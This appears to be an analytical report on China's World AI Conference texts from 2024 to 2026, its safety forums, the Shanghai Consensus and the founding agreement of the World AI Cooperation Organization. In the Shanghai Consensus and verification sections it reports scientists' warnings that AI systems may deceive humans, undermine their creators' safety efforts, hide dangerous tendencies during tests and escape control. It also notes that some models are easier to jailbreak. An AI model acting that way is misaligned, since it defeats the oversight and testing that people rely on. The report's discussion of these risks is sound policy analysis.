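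The safety part of the declaration mainly covers personal data, hacking, disinformation and use by terrorists or criminals. It encourages governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to set up ethics reviews. Shanghai's 2022 Regulations contain similar ideas. The declaration calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, under human supervision. It does not mention that an advanced system might resist that supervision.

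On governance, the declaration supports using the United Nations as the main channel, giving developing countries a greater voice, and sharing methods for testing and certifying AI. The part on public participation promises consultations and surveys to give ordinary people a say in decisions about AI. The last part, on welfare, covers health care, education, care for the elderly and the environment. The declaration contains no deadlines, budget or way to check whether anyone has done what it describes.

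### The Action Plan of 2025

The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the conference's opening on 26 July 2025. Its introduction, which Geopolitechs (2025) reproduced in English, describes AI as a potential "international public good". Much of the plan repeats the declaration's aims, but it is more specific about how to achieve them.

Under the plan, countries would build more clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, with help for poorer countries. They would also agree on standards for how much energy and water AI uses, and encourage low-power chips. The plan calls for data to flow freely but lawfully across borders, and for good-quality datasets that reflect different cultures. It also encourages public bodies to lead by example in using AI and to check the safety of their own systems.

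The open-source provisions go further than anything in the declaration. The drafters wanted international communities where developers share code and models, with a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for them.

The safety provisions are the biggest advance. They include:

- risk assessments, with emergency plans for when something goes wrong
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
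- shared platforms for safety tests whose results several countries accept
- more research into why models behave as they do and how to make them safer
- ways to trace misuse back to its source

Countries would avoid a lot of duplicated work by accepting each other's test results. If a laboratory in Shanghai checked whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator in Brazil could use the result instead of repeating the test. The two countries would first have to agree on the test and the passing score. The Brazilian regulator would also need a way to know that the laboratory had tested the same model the company was selling.

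The plan relies on existing international bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, for standards. It proposes training and joint laboratories to build capacity, mainly for developing countries. It also supports the early launch of a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue between governments.

Like the declaration, the plan is not binding. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and that no public document identified a government body responsible for carrying it out.

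### What the 2026 Chair's Statement changed

The main text of 2026 is a chair's statement, a more modest form that normally gives the host's account of a meeting and does not require other delegations to agree on every line. Its 15 points, printed in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), still include some of the most direct language on frontier AI to come out of the conference.

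The statement warns that advances in the most capable models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It says leading companies "should advance R&D with prudence", build in guardrails and deploy their models safely. It also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace what the agents did. The earlier declaration addressed companies mostly through general appeals for self-discipline.

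The new text omits some of the 2025 detail, including the shared testing platforms, the framework for threat information and the call for more research into how models work. It supports mutual recognition of standards, which is related but much vaguer. Its point on open source adds that governments should "respect the independent choices of enterprises", which leaves room for Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models. It also proposes considering international trade rules for AI and has more on protecting workers.

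The conference also produced other texts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. The other texts included a plan on AI ethics and an initiative from the internet regulator on governing AI agents. New documents come out every July, which makes it easy to lose track of what happened to the previous set.

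### What happened to the Action Plan

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a review that a Fudan University team prepared for WAIC 2026, gives the most detailed Chinese account of what the declarations have achieved. It argues that since the Action Plan, AI governance has moved from principles towards institutions, training and actual projects. The team is hardly neutral, because its members work at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened at the same WAIC ceremony that launched the plan, as the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) shows. In August 2026 Yao also praised the new Chair's Statement in an article for Xinhua.

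Their best evidence concerns the UN. The General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Action Plan had supported both. But UN members had already committed to the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, as Tanner and colleagues explain. China supported a process that was already under way, which is useful but a smaller achievement than starting one.

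The review also describes practical projects. In Malaysia, for example, Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. This fits the plan's aim of wider access, but it also fits the companies' commercial interests, so it is hard to know what the plan added. WAICO is a clearer case of follow-through, since Li proposed it at WAIC 2025 and countries signed its founding agreement a year later.

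The safety provisions have produced much less. The summary by Yao's team of what China has done under the plan lists work with international bodies, open models, training, infrastructure and industrial uses, but no shared safety testing. The nearest thing is an initiative that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, launched in Geneva in July 2026. It invites organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models. There is no sign of a scheme for accepting one another's test results, or of the framework for sharing information about threats.

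### The safety forums

The safety discussions are often more substantial than the official texts. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when WAIC had more than 100 smaller forums in all. Concordia AI has run one of these safety and governance forums each year since 2024. Speakers at the first included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

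In 2025 one of the main sessions was also about safety for the first time. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, organised the session. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. In the main forum Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April, warned that humans could become unable to predict and control AI that is in charge of its own training.

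The same session produced a new version of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. Five more companies signed, which brought the total to 22, and all promised to take part in international discussions on safety. The new text covers risks in "frontier fields" but does not define them, and it no longer mentions agents or robots by name. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies apply the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does.

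A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had called the conference an early "litmus test" of how seriously China's top leaders would take frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was mixed at best. Li said humans should always control AI, much as he had the year before, and the company commitments remained voluntary.

Xi went further in his 2026 speech, when he spoke of preventing "loss of control". Arcesati identifies this as his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She says he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it, which is a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

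That year's Concordia AI forum covered open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The speakers included Bengio, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Amandeep Singh Gill, a senior UN official. Concordia AI also launched the second version of its risk-monitoring platform at WAIC on 19 July. On 18 July, Tsinghua University brought together more than 300 people, some from UN agencies, to discuss practical ways to govern AI globally, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

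One of the more practical ideas of 2026 came from a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, where a speaker argued that countries with different laws could still agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to report one and when it is urgent, according to Alvin Wang Graylin's account for Asia Society. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining rivals. Several people Graylin met also volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

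### The Shanghai Consensus

The strongest safety statement linked to WAIC, the Shanghai Consensus, came from a separate meeting just before the 2025 conference. The meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought together scientists from China, the United States and Canada since 2023.

Its signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Xue Lan of Tsinghua; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in the United States; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun; and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

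The signatories warned that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks mostly as future ones, but this time the signatories wrote that some current systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", in the words of IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* (2025).

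The statement makes three requests. Developers of frontier models should produce evidence that their models are safe rather than wait for someone else to find the danger. Governments should agree on global red lines for how AI systems behave, and each country should be able to check whether others are keeping to them. Both developers and governments should invest in AI that is safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished system.

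Verification is the hardest of these. A dangerous tendency in a model is harder to check than a number of missiles, because it may show up only in certain conditions, and a model that can deceive people might hide it during a test. An earlier IDAIS statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed in 2024, suggested an international body that could set standards and verify that countries enforce them. It also suggested that countries could refuse market access to those that did not comply.

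No government is known to have adopted the three requests as a package. An archived copy of the IDAIS website from March 2026 lists no later meeting, and no 2026 statement has turned up. But the idea of red lines spread. Later in 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a separate appeal for the UN to set binding red lines.

### Is safety a sideshow?

Critics can point to a large gap between what is said at the forums and what Chinese companies do. Graylin left WAIC 2026 with the impression that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators care most about politically sensitive content. Loss of control was still largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Zhou himself estimated in 2024 that only about 1 percent of AI investment went to safety, according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's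 large role* (2024).

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society report, was more impressed. He saw Chinese laboratories, universities and standards bodies dividing up the work of evaluating advanced models, and judged that Chinese thinking on safety had developed a good deal since the previous WAIC. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was describing safety researchers, while Graylin was mostly describing the companies that build the models.

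The conference is also one of the few places where Chinese and Western safety researchers can meet each other and senior Chinese officials in the same week. On his 2025 trip, apparently his first to China, Hinton met Chen Jining and a vice minister of science. At a workshop that week, Chinese and foreign institutions discussed early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Such meetings can build working relationships even when they produce no agreement.

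That benefit depends on who attends. Thome found that American representation had declined over the years and that the best-known Western technologists from earlier conferences, including Hinton, did not attend in 2026. Bengio and Nelson still appeared on Concordia AI's programme, so researchers continued their exchange in the year when the diplomacy turned most clearly towards developing countries.

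## How is the World AI Cooperation Organization designed, and whom does it serve?

WAICO is to be an intergovernmental body for civilian AI that any state can apply to join. Its founding agreement gives it a broad mandate to spread AI technology and coordinate rules, but hardly any power over its members. It does not yet exist in law. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and China's, in November 2026, is the only one known so far.

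### From principles to a treaty

The idea for WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, gives development and security equal weight and calls on countries to build governance through dialogue. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, traces WAICO to two of these principles: that each country has sovereignty over its own use of AI, and that AI should be a public good, developed under a UN framework so that poorer countries can catch up.

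The initiative created no institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed one at WAIC on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Xi promoted the proposal that autumn at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in South Korea. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit, and Xi presented China there as a champion of multilateral cooperation. By 17 June 2026, China was stepping up preparations for the organization (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

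Kazakhstan's AI ministry put the draft agreement out for public comment until 15 July, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. The minister signed it in Shanghai the next day, so the public can't have had much influence on the text.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the audience. The other signatories that day included deputy prime ministers from Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more states signed at the end of the month, mostly through their ambassadors in China, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows. That made 37. SESEC groups them by region and counts Russia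 as Asian:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
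| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and all the EU's members are missing from the list. More surprisingly, so are India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Thailand had not signed either, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC the day after the ceremony. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories have nearly half of the world's territory and population. That overstates their share of the population, which is about two-fifths without India.

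China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's report of the briefing, which does not name the newcomer. The ministry uses "founding member" to mean a country that has signed the agreement, but none of the 38 will legally be a member until the agreement is in force.

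The spokesman also said China would work to get the organisation running, which implies that it was not yet running. There is no sign so far of a first Council session, a head of the Secretariat or premises in Shanghai.

### What the agreement sets up

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the main articles. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

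- to develop human-centred AI that is available to all
- to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment"
- to narrow the AI divide by making the technology more accessible
- to deal jointly with AI's risks

"Non-discriminatory" is a pointed word from a country that cannot freely buy the best American chips.

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists what it may do. The organisation would match members that need AI systems with members that can supply them, help countries build their skills, and coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards. It would also support joint research and open-source development, and work with the UN and other international organisations.

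The matching service is the most concrete of these functions. If Zambia's health ministry wanted software to read X-rays in clinics without a radiologist, it could send the request to WAICO, and an institute in another member state could offer a model and train the staff. Somebody would still have to check that the model works on Zambian patients and on the clinics' older machines, but WAICO's listed functions don't include such checks.

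The civilian limit may also be hard to apply. A model that finds software flaws is useful to a bank's security team and to a military hacker, and both may want the same training.

Articles 5 and 6 create two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. The Council, made up of the members, makes decisions and elects a chairperson at its annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It may also set up subsidiary bodies and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

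Any state can join with the Council's approval (Article 10), and the agreement sets no criteria for applicants. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice (Article 17), but it must still settle what it owes.

Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution based on the country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Each class stands for a number of units, so a country in a ten-unit class pays ten times as much as one in a one-unit class. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model hard to explain. One practical advantage is that most countries already have a postal class, so the members would not have to negotiate a new scale.

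WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard will matter if a company that sells data centres offers to pay for the service that introduces buyers to sellers.

### How many votes carry a decision

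The Council has a quorum when two-thirds of all members attend, and under Article 7 it should decide by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass the decision.

Two-thirds of the 29 members must attend, which means at least 20. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a decision needs two-thirds of their votes, which means at least 14. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65 percent, just short of two-thirds.

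Magliveras also warns that if only three states have ratified, a single vote could decide. The quorum would then be two, so this could happen if one of the two members present abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes. Otherwise both would have to agree, because two-thirds of two is more than one. Many international organisations do not count abstentions, and WAICO's Council would have to decide in its rules of procedure whether to count them.

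| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that everyone present votes. In a large Council, slightly less than half of the members can decide for all. Each member has one vote, so China's vote counts the same as Lesotho's, and with three members the other two could outvote China.

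Magliveras is right to worry about the early period, although his figures are inaccurate. The first few states to ratify could write the rules of procedure, adopt the financial regulations and set the scale of contributions, and the others would join after the organisation's working practices were established. China has ratified, so it will take part from the start, but most of the other signatories may not.

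### No inspectors, no binding standards

Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argued for a much stronger organisation of the same name in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang's main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, checks the design of facilities and takes environmental samples. Huang's version of WAICO would set binding standards for high-risk AI, including safety tests, and monitor whether members complied. It would have a centre for evaluating frontier models, a shared pool of computing power and an advisory council where affected communities and developers could give their views.

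Almost none of this is in the agreement as Magliveras describes it. WAICO's functions do not include inspecting laboratories, setting binding safety standards or penalising members that ignore them. Magliveras thinks the organisation might still produce binding principles without a new treaty. That seems doubtful, because its listed functions are to align rules, build consensus and share good practice, and a member can take part in all of them without changing its own law.

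A weak mandate makes an organisation quicker to found. WAICO went from Li's proposal to signature in less than a year, whereas the atomic agency's statute took many years, as Huang points out. Huang recommends starting with a general convention and adding stricter protocols as states become willing. The signed agreement does not rule out this approach, and the Council could set up a testing centre as a subsidiary body. Members would probably have to consent separately before the centre's findings could bind them.

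### What China offers, and why countries sign

Xi called WAICO a major Chinese move to "answer the call of the Global South" when he opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His pledges were more specific than the agreement. Caixin Global lists 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries over five years, and AI cooperation centres with six regional and political blocs, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China will also install its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries.

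These are promises by China and do not depend on WAICO, which has no budget or staff of its own yet. The training is also modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than 30 for each of the other signatories even if all the places went to them.

Guterres warmly welcomed the plan, calling the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that every nation "needs a seat at the table". He also praised China's open-source models and asked for affordable computing power and mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. His presence lent WAICO some prestige, but WAICO is not a UN body.

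Kazakhstan has explained its reasons more fully than most signatories. Its ministry expected membership to provide access to other countries' good practice and help close the technological gap. It foresaw no negative social, economic or legal consequences, which is reasonable given how little the agreement requires of its members.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI, according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (President of Kazakhstan, 2026). He offered to host WAICO's first meeting in his country's capital and a regional office for Central Asia. He also wanted an international network of AI schools under the organisation and hoped to attract technology investors, "first of all, from China".

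Tokayev also raised safety, saying that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and govern it. He called for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, and for a permanent panel of experts on regulation and ethics. If WAICO ever takes up safety testing, the push could come from a member like Kazakhstan as easily as from China. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted better access to advanced models and computing power.

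### A vehicle for norms, or a container for projects?

CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collected assessments by three experts. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, expects WAICO to normalise a model of governance in which states control information and human rights law hardly constrains them. He thinks it can succeed without replacing existing bodies, because an organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and coordinates research gradually shapes what governments regard as normal practice, and they can then argue for the same approach elsewhere.

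WAICO's design partly supports Caster's argument. Only states can be members, and only states and intergovernmental organisations can be observers. Companies and charities may give WAICO money, but they are not guaranteed a voice in it. Still, Caster concedes that China's bid for leadership is "more aspirational than impactful" so far. WAICO also has not yet written any standards that could be judged.

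Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO on present evidence mostly as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she thinks it may be a mistake to start from norms. WAICO may also bring China more partners and a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Norms could still spread, but more through infrastructure and models than through documents. A ministry that built its services on a Chinese open-weight model would inherit the model's safeguards and content restrictions, at least until the ministry's engineers changed them.

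Blablová's reading fits the known facts better. Xi's pledges are Chinese programmes, Tokayev's requests were largely about investment and training, and the agreement lists matching supply with demand among WAICO's main functions. Her account also includes a possible safety benefit. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing of the models its members adopt, users of those models would be safer.

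The third expert, the economist Alicia García Herrero, doubts that Chinese companies will profit much. She thinks Xi wants open-weight models to become the world's default, and that cheap models will spread quickly in poorer countries. But a company that gives its model away cannot charge much for it. WAICO could therefore bring Chinese developers many more users without making them financially strong enough to keep competing.

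### The UN, Pax Silica and countries that join everything

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ten days before the signing, and it was open to all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. WAICO's advantage would be that it is permanent, with its own staff and annual contributions. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

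The UN's scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, collects evidence for governments and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. WAICO would be free to recommend policies but has no comparable scientific body. Article 3 commits WAICO to promoting "convergence" with the UN process, although no formal link is known.

Magliveras argues that WAICO is filling a gap left by the UN, whose AI initiatives cannot produce binding law. He describes the UN's failure convincingly, but WAICO is not designed to produce binding rules either. He more plausibly suggests that the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of its discussions if the new body did produce serious rules.

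The UN's consultations before the dialogue help to explain WAICO's priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO consists only of governments, so it is likely to share their ranking.

Neither the United States nor the EU is known to have responded formally to WAICO, but both took part in other international work on AI that summer. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The EU and nine countries joined it in June, bringing it to 24 signatories. At the UN dialogue, the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative asked for independent scientific evidence and warned of a race to the bottom. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out of WAICO because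 it has its own AI law, but that can't be the whole reason, since Kazakhstan signed despite having an AI law too.

On 23 July the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a discussion of the rival forums on condition that speakers not be named. Speakers called WAICO more an exercise in "optics" than a set of clear commitments, and complained that it had few high-level signatories and few from Africa. The criticism of its commitments is fair, but the complaint about Africa is not, because ten of the 29 original signatories were African. Several participants were also unsure what Pax Silica had to offer, as it has no public framework or roadmap. Some feared that the two initiatives together would divide AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp.

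Many governments are avoiding that choice. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7 summit of rich democracies as partner countries in June, then signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai in July. For these countries, WAICO is another source of technology and influence, and it is easy to belong to as long as it demands little of them.

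### What Shanghai gets

The headquarters should bring diplomats, permanent staff and visiting delegations to Shanghai throughout the year, whereas WAIC brings them for a few days in July. Shanghai companies that want to sell abroad would have foreign officials nearby. SESEC sees a division of labour in which Beijing, home of the new World Data Organization, leads on data governance and Shanghai leads on AI development and cooperation.

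China's national government signed and ratified the agreement and will cast the country's vote in the Council, so Shanghai does not gain a say in WAICO's decisions. The first meeting may also take place outside the city if the members accept Tokayev's invitation.
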